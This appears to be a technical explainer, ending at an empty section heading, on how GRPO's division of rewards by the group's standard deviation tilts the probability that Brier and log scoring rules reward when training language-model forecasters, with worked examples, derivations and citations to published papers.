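# Advantage normalization in GRPO and whether proper scoring rules still reward truthful probabilities

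## How does GRPO turn a forecast's score into a training signal?

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO was developed to improve mathematical reasoning, but since 2025 researchers have also used it to train forecasters. The model reads a question about an uncertain event, reasons in text and gives a probability, and the reward compares that probability with what happened. Statisticians have long known how to choose a reward that is highest on average when the model reports the true probability. But GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and that division has turned out to matter for forecasting.

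### Scores that favour the true probability

Write $q$ for the true probability of an event, $p$ for the report (the probability that the model states) and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule $S(p,y)$ assigns a number to each pair of report and outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximize. They call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one:

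$$q\,S(q,1)+(1-q)\,S(q,0) \;>\; q\,S(p,1)+(1-q)\,S(p,0)\quad\text{for every } p\neq q.$$

They trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least to Good in 1952.

The best-known example comes from weather forecasting. The Brier reward is minus the squared difference between report and outcome, $-(p-y)^2$. The event happens with probability $q$, which gives $-(1-p)^2$, and fails to happen with probability $1-q$, which gives $-p^2$. The expected reward is therefore

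$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

The derivative of the expected score with respect to $p$ is $2(q-p)$, which is zero only at $p=q$. The second derivative is $-2$, so the expected score is highest there. If $q$ is 0.7, a report of 0.7 earns $-0.21$ on average, a report of 0.9 earns $-0.25$ and a report of 1 earns $-0.30$.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test, such as the negative distance, $-|p-y|$. At $q=0.7$ its expected value is $-0.7+0.4p$, which increases with $p$, so the best report is 1. Properness alone is also not enough for training. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on whether the report falls on the correct side of one half, so 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score and the model isn't trained towards 0.7.

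The other common choice is the log reward, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome: $\log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it does not. Its expected value, $q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$, has the derivative $(q-p)/(p(1-p))$, which is again zero only at $p=q$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) completes the proof by showing that the function is strictly concave. The log reward penalizes large errors more heavily than the Brier reward does. With $q=0.7$, moving the report from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the expected loss from misreporting by about 8 under the Brier reward and by about 28 under the log reward. A report of exactly 1 receives a log reward of negative infinity if the event does not happen.

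Training code has to avoid that infinity. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) let the model report only whole percentages from 1 to 99 in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead set a minimum value for the probability in *ALPHABET*, a paper on training forecasting agents, and note that the log score is then no longer exactly proper over all possible reports.

Published Brier scores aren't always directly comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Many papers leave out the minus sign, so lower is better. Papers on questions with several options, including Ye and colleagues' paper, add up the squared errors over all the options, which doubles the score for a yes/no question. A forecaster who always answers one half on yes/no questions scores 0.25 if only one option's error is counted and 0.5 if both are.

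### From reward to update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and draws each token from a probability distribution that its parameters $\theta$ determine. A complete sampled answer, reasoning and final probability included, is a rollout. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the probability $\pi_\theta(o\mid x)$ of the whole rollout $o$ in answer to the question $x$. Policy-gradient methods change the parameters in the direction

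$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid x)\big],\qquad A=r-b.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline (typically an estimate of the model's average reward on this question) and $A$ is the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes this rollout more likely. The advantage sets the size and sign of the step in that direction, so the update makes the rollout more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

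GRPO can only raise or lower the probability of answers the model sampled. It never differentiates the score with respect to $p$ or corrects a report of 0.9 to 0.7. With a strictly proper reward, rollouts that end near $q$ receive higher rewards on average than rollouts that end elsewhere, so they should become more likely over many updates. This argument requires the advantage to rank reports in the same order as the expected reward does.

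### One GRPO step

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics. The standard method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns its baseline with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model trained on judgements of whether answers were right or wrong. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

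For a forecasting question the step goes as follows. The model samples a group of $G$ rollouts, which end in the reports $p_1,\dots,p_G$. Once the outcome $y$ is known, each rollout gets its reward $r_i=S(p_i,y)$. The program computes the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation, and sets

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)+\varepsilon}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives this same advantage, so the update treats the whole answer as one action. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the rollouts receive the same reward. *DeepSeekMath* omits it from its formula, but Bereket and Leskovec include it, as do Ye and colleagues.

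Suppose the four forecasts in a group are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward is the Brier reward. The table shows the arithmetic for both possible outcomes, omitting $\varepsilon$.

| Report | Event happens: reward | minus mean | divided by spread | Event does not happen: reward | minus mean | divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.085 | −1.50 | −0.36 | +0.215 | +1.28 |
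| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.015 | −0.26 | −0.49 | +0.085 | +0.51 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.035 | +0.62 | −0.64 | −0.065 | −0.39 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.065 | +1.14 | −0.81 | −0.235 | −1.40 |

The last part of the step is the update itself, which GRPO takes over from PPO. For each token, let $\rho$ be the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that sampled it. The objective for that token is

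$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,A_i\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing further once its probability has grown by a fifth, and a token with a negative advantage earns nothing further once its probability has shrunk by a fifth. This guards against going too far when a program makes several updates on the same samples. On the first update $\rho$ equals 1 and the formula reduces to the plain policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

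### A whole group, one outcome

A mathematics problem has a fixed answer. In a group of 64 attempts, some may be right and some wrong, and comparing them gives information about which line of reasoning to reinforce. A forecasting question resolves only once, and the program scores the whole group on that outcome. In the table, the rollout that reported 0.9 scores highest if the event happens, and the one that reported 0.6 scores highest if it doesn't. When the true probability is 0.7, the truthful report scores highest in neither case. A larger group would not help, because 64 reports scored on one outcome provide no more evidence about the event's probability than four do.

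Training can favor truthful reports only on average over many questions. Suppose the model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart, and seven in ten resolve yes. Weighting the two "minus mean" columns by 0.7 and 0.3 gives average advantages of $+0.005$ for the report of 0.6, $+0.015$ for 0.7, $+0.005$ for 0.8 and $-0.025$ for 0.9. The true probability, 0.7, has the highest average advantage, although it does not have the highest advantage on any single question.

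Bereket and Leskovec built a test case that makes this averaging easy to see. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories and gave each category a hidden rate of yes answers. Their toy model's only input is the category, so it can't distinguish between questions in the same category. Each category has about 500 questions on average, enough to estimate a rate of 0.7 to within roughly two percentage points.

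In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 yes/no questions about real events from the prediction market Polymarket, on topics from product launches to football results to the temperature in London. No two questions are identical, so the averaging has to happen across questions the model treats as similar. They showed the model the questions in chronological order and only once each, because on a second pass it had begun to memorize outcomes and overfitted badly.

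Ye and colleagues define the "true probability" of a one-off event as the chance of the outcome given the question, the date and the evidence the forecaster has gathered. Under this definition, $q$ depends on both the event and the available information, so it changes as news comes in. They use this to get more training data from each event by scoring forecasts made on several dates against the same final result, which turned their 1,028 events into 3,965 pairs of event and date. The extra pairs show the model more states of evidence, but the number of independent outcomes is still at most 1,028.

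### Measuring whether the probabilities are honest

Since nobody observes $q$ for a real event, a check on a trained forecaster has to pool many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ forecasts into bins by the reported probability. In bin $k$, with $n_k$ forecasts, let $\bar p_k$ be the average report and $f_k$ the share of events that happened. Then

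$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|f_k-\bar p_k\big|.$$

Bereket and Leskovec compute ECE with ten bins. Turtel and colleagues also use ten bins, with the same number of forecasts in each. ECE depends on such choices, so differences in ECE are more informative between models in the same paper than between papers.

Calibration is also cheap to achieve on its own. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE of zero and is useless. The Brier score captures both sides, and Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it (lower is better here):

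$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(f_k-p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where $p_k$ is the report shared by the forecasts in bin $k$ and $\bar y$ is the overall share of events that happened. Reliability is an error term, and zero is best. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, so more is better. Uncertainty depends on the events alone. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple reading of the first term: it is the amount by which the score would improve if one replaced every report with the frequency actually observed for that report. He also warns that the three terms do not add up exactly when one bin holds a range of different reports.

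Suppose half the events in a set are of a kind that happens 70 percent of the time, and the other half are of a kind that happens 30 percent of the time. A forecaster who tells the two kinds apart and reports 0.7 and 0.3 has a reliability term of 0, a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster who separates them just as well but reports 0.9 and 0.1 has the same resolution, but the reliability term rises to 0.04, the ECE is 0.2, and the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for answering 0.5 every time. Reporting 1 and 0 gives a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Accuracy, the share of events whose outcome the forecaster rated more likely than not, is 70 percent in all three cases, so an accuracy benchmark would not detect the difference.

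A strictly proper reward should steer a model to the first of these forecasters, but that guarantee concerns the expected score, and GRPO trains on the advantage. GRPO computes the advantage by dividing each group's centred scores by a number that depends on the outcome, which in the table above is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish whether the report with the highest average advantage is still the true probability.

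## Why is subtracting the group average harmless while dividing by its spread is not?

Subtracting the group's average takes the same amount from every rollout, so it cannot favour one report over another, while dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each outcome counts. The standard deviation's dependence on the outcome isn't enough to explain the harm, because the average depends on the outcome too. In the group of four forecasts above, the average reward is −0.075 if the event happens and −0.575 if it doesn't.

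### Subtracting the average

Take one question $x$, and write $u_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)$ for the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability. Averaged over everything the model might answer, this gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)=\sum_o\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(o\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the model can't make every answer more likely at once.

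Now hold the outcome $y$ fixed, and write $g_y=\mathbb{E}[u_i\,S(p_i,y)]$ for the direction that raises the model's average score if $y$ is what happens. The group average $\bar r$ contains rollout $i$'s own reward with weight $1/G$, plus the rewards of the other $G-1$ rollouts. The model samples the rollouts independently, so for any other rollout $j$ the average of $u_i r_j$ is the average of $u_i$ times the average of $r_j$, which is zero. Only the rollout's own reward survives:

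$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(r_i-\bar r)\mid y\big]=g_y-\tfrac1G\,g_y=\tfrac{G-1}{G}\,g_y.$$

Averaging over the two outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(r_i-\bar r)\big]=\tfrac{G-1}{G}\big[q\,g_1+(1-q)\,g_0\big].$$

The bracket is the gradient of the model's expected score, and a strictly proper score is highest on average at the true probability. Mean-centred GRPO (GRPO without the division) therefore moves the parameters in the right direction on average for every group size above 1. Bereket and Leskovec prove this for the advantage of a single report, and Ye and colleagues prove it for the whole update. The factor makes the average step smaller but doesn't change its direction. It is 3/4 in the groups of four that Bereket and Leskovec used with a language model and 15/16 in the groups of 16 that Ye and colleagues used. It would disappear if the average subtracted from each rollout's reward left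 out that reward.

Using the outcome in the baseline is harmless, even though the model did not know the outcome when it answered. Suppose the baseline were fixed at −0.225, the average reward over the four reports and both outcomes. All four reports would then get positive advantages (+0.065 to +0.215) if the event happened and negative ones (−0.135 to −0.585) if it didn't. Over many questions, these would average out to the same advantages that the group average gives, but any single update would mostly reflect luck. The group average removes this luck because it is higher when the event happens and lower when it doesn't.

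In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) proved the general principle for systems whose rewards depend partly on random inputs outside their control. One of their examples is a program that sends arriving jobs to one of two servers. If a burst of large jobs follows a decision, the queues grow and the decision looks bad even if it was sensible. Their theorem allows the baseline to depend on the entire later sequence of arrivals, which the program could not see when it acted, without biasing the gradient. The proof applies the zero-sum identity above separately to each possible sequence. In this example, a baseline that took the arrivals into account cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in tests by 33 percent, compared with an ordinary baseline.

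*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a less technical example. Alice wins a game because her teammate Megan is strong. Ordinary training makes all of Alice's moves more likely, including the poor ones. Nothing Alice did caused Megan's skill, so the baseline can take it into account even though it was unknown before the game. The baseline is then close to 1, the reward for winning, and Alice's moves get almost no credit.

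In both cases the hindsight information must not depend on the action. For forecasting, this means the report must not influence the event. Questions about past events meet this condition because the event was over before the model answered.

Each rollout's reward must also depend on that rollout alone, apart from the outcome. Otherwise the average of $u_i r_j$ is no longer zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that break this condition, such as a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. The expected update then includes a response's effect on the other rewards with weight $-1/(G-1)$, so GRPO trains each response partly to lower the scores of the others. The paper tests this on survey questions, with a reward meant to make the model's answers match the distribution of human opinion. With groups of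 two, GRPO raised the squared distance from the human distribution from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected estimator lowered it to 0.08. A Brier or log reward has no such term, because $S(p_i,y)$ contains no other rollout's report. A forecasting reward with a diversity bonus would have one, and even mean-centred GRPO would then miss the intended target.

Training code can also introduce a bias by discarding groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines right-or-wrong rewards when the program keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose the model gets an easy question right 99 percent of the time, so that a right answer is worth 0.01 more than the average answer. In the groups of four that the program keeps, the centred advantage of a right answer averages about 0.25, because every kept group contains at least one wrong answer. Dividing by the standard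 deviation rescales this bias without removing it. A similar filter would matter less for forecasts. A group of forecasts has no spread only if all its reports are the same, and that doesn't depend on the outcome. Such a group adds nothing to the update, so dropping it changes how much the question counts but not the direction of its update.

### Dividing by the spread

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update because the baseline multiplies $u_i$, whose average is zero. Dividing by the spread rescales $u_i r_i$, whose average, $g_y$, is not zero. So if GRPO divides by a larger number when the event doesn't happen than when it does, $g_0$ shrinks relative to $g_1$, and no later step corrects this.

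Suppose ten questions look the same to the model and seven of them resolve yes. With the four reports in the example, GRPO divides by 0.057 on each yes question and by 0.168 on each no question, so a yes question counts 2.96 times as much as a no question. The seven yes questions together count as much as 20.7 no questions, and there are only 3 no questions, so the yes questions have 87 percent of the total weight (20.7 out of 23.7). The model gets the update that a mean-centred method would give it if the event happened 87 percent of the time.

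The general calculation follows the same steps. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean scores of the model's reports under the two outcomes, and let the score spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of those scores. With group scaling (the division by the group's standard deviation), the expected advantage of a report $p$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[A(p)]\approx q\,\frac{S(p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1+\varepsilon}+(1-q)\,\frac{S(p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0+\varepsilon}.$$

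The terms with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the same for every $p$, so they play no part in which report does best. Write $Z$ for the sum of the two weights, $q/(\sigma_1+\varepsilon)$ and $(1-q)/(\sigma_0+\varepsilon)$. The rest is then

$$Z\big[\tilde q\,S(p,1)+(1-\tilde q)\,S(p,0)\big],\qquad \tilde q=\frac{q/(\sigma_1+\varepsilon)}{q/(\sigma_1+\varepsilon)+(1-q)/(\sigma_0+\varepsilon)}.$$

The bracket is the expected score of a report on an event whose probability is $\tilde q$. Since $S$ is strictly proper, the best report is $\tilde q$. This is the tilted target, the probability that the update rewards in place of the true one. The score is still proper, but it now elicits the wrong probability. The formula is simplest in terms of odds:

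$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0+\varepsilon}{\sigma_1+\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the true odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. Dividing by the spread multiplies them by 2.96, giving odds of 6.9, or a probability of 0.87. The table shows the effect on each report, averaged over the outcome, with the same four reports in every group.

| Report | Expected Brier reward | Average advantage, mean-centred GRPO | Average advantage with group scaling |
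|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.22 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Mean-centred GRPO ranks the four reports by expected reward. Group scaling ranks 0.9 first, although it has the lowest expected reward, and gives the truthful report a slightly negative advantage. The report of 0.9 comes first because it is the closest to 0.87. If the model could report exactly 0.87, it would get an expected Brier reward of −0.24, compared with −0.21 for the truthful report.

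The two spreads differ because the Brier reward is curved. Between reports of 0.6 and 0.9, the reward rises by 0.15 if the event happens and falls by 0.45 if it doesn't. The large penalty for reporting 0.9 when the event doesn't happen should deter overconfidence. But that penalty also widens the spread by which GRPO divides, so it has much less effect on training. The log reward gives nearly the same result. With the same four reports, its spread is 0.151 if the event happens and 0.521 if it doesn't, and the tilted target is 0.89. Dividing by the spread again moves the highest average advantage from the truthful report to 0.9.

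Statisticians knew about this kind of distortion by 2011. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) discusses the effects of judging forecasters mainly on extreme events such as financial crises and earthquakes. It credits Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) with the proof that a proper score stops being proper when multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that varies with the outcome. The best report for each outcome is then proportional to its weight times its true probability. Setting $w(1)=1/(\sigma_1+\varepsilon)$ and $w(0)=1/(\sigma_0+\varepsilon)$ gives the tilted target.

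Lerch and colleagues also show in a simulation how badly such weights can mislead. One forecaster knows the average of the distribution from which each observation comes, and another, whom they call the extremist, always adds 2.5 to that average. Over all observations, the extremist has a much worse log score, 5.90 against 1.22 (lower is better). But if only the highest 5 percent of observations count, the extremist does better, 1.88 against 2.30. The analyst chooses the weights in this simulation, while in GRPO they come from the spread of the model's own reports, so the tilted target changes as the model changes.

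### How firm is the derivation?

The result for the average is exact at any group size, but the formula for the tilted target is not, because a group's standard deviation varies from one sample to the next and depends on the same reports that it rescales. The published proofs handle this in different ways.

Bereket and Leskovec work out the expected advantage of one report, which is the average of a ratio. They replace it with a ratio of averages, and this takes two simplifications. They assume that the group is large enough for one particular report to have hardly any effect on the expected spread, and they ignore the dependence between the group's mean and its standard deviation. In a real sample these two move together, since one very bad score both lowers the mean and widens the spread. Bereket and Leskovec accordingly present the formula as an approximation. (The last line of their derivation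 prints $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ with plus signs where the line before has minus signs. The weights are unaffected.)

Ye and colleagues prove the result for the whole update and for any number of possible outcomes. They hold the outcome fixed and let the group grow. By the law of large numbers, the group's mean then approaches $\mu_y$, its standard deviation approaches $\sigma_y$, the average of $u_i$ approaches zero, and the average of $u_i r_i$ approaches $g_y$. The numerator and denominator of the update each converge, so their ratio does too, however they are related in small groups. The proof therefore doesn't need Bereket and Leskovec's independence assumption.

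A quantity can converge while its average does not, so the proof must also show that the average update converges. Ye and colleagues do this by bounding the update. If no score is larger than $C_S$ in absolute value and no $u_i$ is longer than $C_\psi$, the update's length is at most $2C_\psi C_S/\varepsilon$. The proof therefore needs the constant $\varepsilon$, as the code does. It also needs finite scores, which the log reward gives as long as no report is exactly 0 or 1.

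The proof simplifies real training in three ways. It assumes that all the rollouts in a group have the same evidence, but in Ye and colleagues' system each rollout runs its own searches and may read different articles, so the rewards in a group also differ because the evidence differs. It leaves out the full reward's penalty for badly formatted answers, although a single such answer can widen the spread for the whole group. It also treats the weights as fixed at the current model, so it describes the direction of one update but doesn't establish where training will end up.

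The choice between $G$ and $G-1$ in the standard deviation matters less. Ye and colleagues divide the sum of squares by $G$ in the proof and by $G-1$ in the code, but switching between them multiplies the spreads for both outcomes by the same factor, which cancels in the tilted target (apart from the tiny $\varepsilon$). Dividing the centered rewards by any number that is the same for both outcomes would be harmless for the same reason.

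The distortion is also severe in very small groups, where it can be worked out by hand. In a group of two, as Gao and colleagues point out, scaling keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The higher report gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, however far apart the two reports are, and the lower report gets the opposite. The higher report therefore has an average advantage of $q-(1-q)$, which is +0.4 at $q=0.7$. Suppose one report is a truthful 0.7 and the other is 0.99. With the Brier reward, the report of 0.99 has an average advantage of −0.04 under mean-centred GRPO and +0.4 with group scaling.

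The same thing happens in a group of four where three rollouts report the true probability of 0.7 and the fourth reports 0.99. Whatever the reward, a single value that differs from three identical ones always lies $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ standard deviations from the mean. The report of 0.99 therefore gets +1.73 if the event happens and −1.73 if it doesn't, which averages to +0.69, while each truthful report averages −0.23. A lone report of 0.71 would also average +0.69, so the size of the exaggeration doesn't matter. If we subtracted the mean without dividing, the Brier reward would give the report of 0.99 an average advantage of −0.06, so it is the division that favors the overconfident report.

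### Equal spreads and lost weights

If the two score spreads are equal, the factor $(\sigma_0+\varepsilon)/(\sigma_1+\varepsilon)$ in the odds formula is 1, so the target is the true probability and there is no distortion. Ye and colleagues prove that, for an event that is neither certain nor impossible, the target is the true probability only if the spreads are equal. With more than two outcomes, all the spreads have to be equal.

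The spread can be the same for both outcomes. Reports of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 are symmetric around one half, so under the Brier reward they produce the same four scores for either outcome, in opposite order, and the spread is 0.112 in both cases. At $q=0.7$ the report of 0.65 correctly has the highest average advantage with or without the division. The four reports in the table are well above one half, and their spreads for the two outcomes differ by a factor of three. GRPO doesn't keep a model's reports symmetric around one half, and they generally won't be if the model has learned anything about likely or unlikely events.

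A very large $\varepsilon$ would also make the two divisors nearly equal. In the example, $\varepsilon=1$ would lower the tilted target from 0.87 to 0.72. But $\varepsilon$ would then make up most of each divisor, and the method would be close to mean-centred GRPO with a smaller step. Ye and colleagues tested group scaling with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, which is negligible beside a spread of 0.057.

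Ye and colleagues give a second argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the group. Change the score by multiplying it by a positive number $a_y$ and adding a number $b_y$, both of which may depend on the outcome:

$$S^\star(p,y)=a_y\,S(p,y)+b_y.$$

All the rollouts in a group share one outcome. Subtracting the average removes $b_y$, and what remains is $a_y$ times the old centred rewards. The standard deviation is also $a_y$ times the old one, so the division removes $a_y$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, every rollout gets exactly the advantage it had under the original score. (With $\varepsilon$, the denominator becomes the old standard deviation plus $\varepsilon/a_y$, a difference far too small to matter here.)

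Losing $b_y$ does no damage, because an amount added to every report's score can't change which report is best. Losing $a_y$ does. The expected value of the new score gives the yes outcome the weight $q\,a_1$ and the no outcome the weight $(1-q)\,a_0$, so the best report is now

$$\frac{q\,a_1}{q\,a_1+(1-q)\,a_0}.$$

At $q=0.7$, the best report under the plain Brier reward is 0.7. If the reward is instead tripled on questions that resolve yes, the best report is 0.875. If it is instead multiplied by 7/3 on questions that resolve no, the best report is 0.5. A method that only subtracts the group mean would optimize each of these three rewards correctly. When GRPO also divides by the group's spread, it computes the same advantages in all three cases, so it can lead to the right report in at most one of them.

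This argument shows that dividing by the spread discards information that the training needs, but finding the probability that GRPO rewards instead still requires the formula for the tilted target. The tilt comes from unequal weights on the outcomes, but multiplying the reward on each outcome by a compensating constant would not cancel it, because GRPO divides that constant out with the rest of the scale. For example, if the Brier penalty were made three times as large on questions that resolve no, the division would remove the factor of three. A correction has to come after the division, or the division has to be removed.

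## Where does the distorted reward push forecasts as training goes on?

The tilted target depends on the two score spreads, which depend on the model's current reports, so the target moves as the model learns. It starts at the true probability if the reports are scattered evenly, and moves away once they settle in one region.

### Scattered reports and concentrated reports

Suppose an untrained model's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A report of 0.8 is then as common as one of 0.2, so the model's scores have the same distribution whichever outcome occurs. Their standard deviation is therefore the same for both outcomes (0.30 with the Brier reward and 1 with the log reward), so the target stays at $q$.

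Bereket and Leskovec simulated how this changes as the reports concentrate. They set the true probability to 0.7 and drew 100,000 groups of 1,000 reports each, in whole percentages from 1 to 99, from three fixed distributions. The first was uniform, the second peaked at 0.7, like the reports of a model that has more or less learned the answer, and the third put almost all its reports near 1. For each report, they compared the average advantage GRPO gave it under the log reward with its true advantage, which they could calculate exactly.

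With the even distribution, GRPO matched the true advantages closely, with or without group scaling. With the hump at 0.7, group scaling gave reports above 0.7 too much credit, and with the reports piled up near 1 the error was larger still. Mean-centred GRPO stayed accurate throughout. The paper plots advantages and gives no targets, but the odds formula yields them when applied to the same three distributions (parameters in brackets):

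| Distribution of reports | Average report | Tilted target, log reward | Tilted target, Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hump at 0.7, Beta(5.7, 3) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Piled up near 1, Beta(50, 1) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a positive feedback loop. Overconfident reports get too much credit, so they become more common. That widens the gap between $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, which gives overconfident reports still more credit. The loop begins when training is going well. The signal is correct while an uninformed model's reports are scattered, and it becomes distorted as the reports gather around the right answer.

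They found the same pattern with the Brier reward and guessed that it holds for strictly proper scores in general because such scores are strictly concave, but they did not prove this.

### Reports bunched around one value

If the reports lie close together, the short derivation below shows whether the guess is right. It does not come from a published paper, although its main step is an old result about scoring rules.

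Let the reports have mean $m$ and a small spread $s$. Over such a short range the score is nearly a straight line in $p$, so the spread of the scores is the steepness of that line times $s$. Write $S_1'(m)$ and $S_0'(m)$ for the slopes of $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ at $p=m$. The slope $S_1'$ is positive, since a higher report scores better if the event happens, and $S_0'$ is negative:

$$\sigma_1\approx S_1'(m)\,s,\qquad \sigma_0\approx -S_0'(m)\,s.$$

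Properness ties the two slopes together. If the true probability were $m$, the expected score $m\,S(p,1)+(1-m)\,S(p,0)$ would have to peak at $p=m$, so its derivative there would be zero:

$$m\,S_1'(m)+(1-m)\,S_0'(m)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\approx\frac{-S_0'(m)}{S_1'(m)}=\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

*Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) obtains the slope condition in the same way. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state it as a theorem and trace it to Shuford and colleagues. For rewards, a differentiable score is proper exactly when its slopes have the form $(1-p)\,w(p)$ if the event happens and $-p\,w(p)$ if it doesn't, for some non-negative weight function $w$. For the Brier reward $w$ is 2 everywhere, and for the log reward it is $1/(p(1-p))$. Smooth proper scores differ only in $w$ (and in constants).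 Since $w$ cancels in the ratio of the spreads, that ratio is the same for all of them, and concavity isn't needed.

Putting the ratio into the odds formula, with $\varepsilon$ ignored, gives

$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}\approx\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The odds of the tilted target are the true odds times the odds of the model's average report. The four reports from 0.6 to 0.9 are a fair test of this formula, although they aren't especially close together. Their mean is 0.75, which has odds of 3, so the formula gives odds of $2.33\times3=7$ and a target of 0.875. The direct calculations gave 0.87 with the Brier reward and 0.89 with the log reward.

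Bayes' rule multiplies odds in this way when two independent pieces of evidence bear on the same question. Group scaling therefore has the same effect as treating the model's current opinion as a second, independent piece of evidence that agrees with it.

If the model starts out truthful, with its reports bunched around $m=q=0.7$, the target is 0.84. If the model moves there, the target becomes 0.93, and if it moves to that target too, the next is 0.97. The table repeats the calculation for other true probabilities. The results are symmetric around one half, so a true probability of 0.3 gives targets of 0.16, 0.07 and 0.03.

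| True probability, and where the reports start | Target at the start | Target once the model gets there | Target after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |

Since the target's odds are $m$'s odds times $q$'s odds, the target lies above $m$ whenever $q$ is above one half and below $m$ whenever $q$ is below one half, whatever $m$ is. For example, a model that reports 0.4 when the truth is 0.7 gets a target of 0.61. That target is too low, but it moves the report up, and the target will still be above the report when the report reaches 0.7. In Bereket and Leskovec's toy experiment with 20 categories, the report for every category ended at the highest available value if its true rate was above one half and at the lowest if it was below.

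The drift is zero only at $q=0.5$. The target then equals $m$ for every $m$, so a model that reports 0.6 for a fair coin isn't corrected towards 0.5.

When reports are tightly bunched around 0.7, none of them is 0.84, so the update can't reward that report. It favours the reports at the upper end of the bunch, and the bunch moves only if the model keeps producing some variety. If all the reports became identical, every advantage would be zero and the model would stay where it was. The formula gives the direction of movement but not its speed. Under the formula, there is no resting point short of 0 or 1 unless $q$ is exactly one half or $\varepsilon$ is large.

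### What is left of the scoring rule

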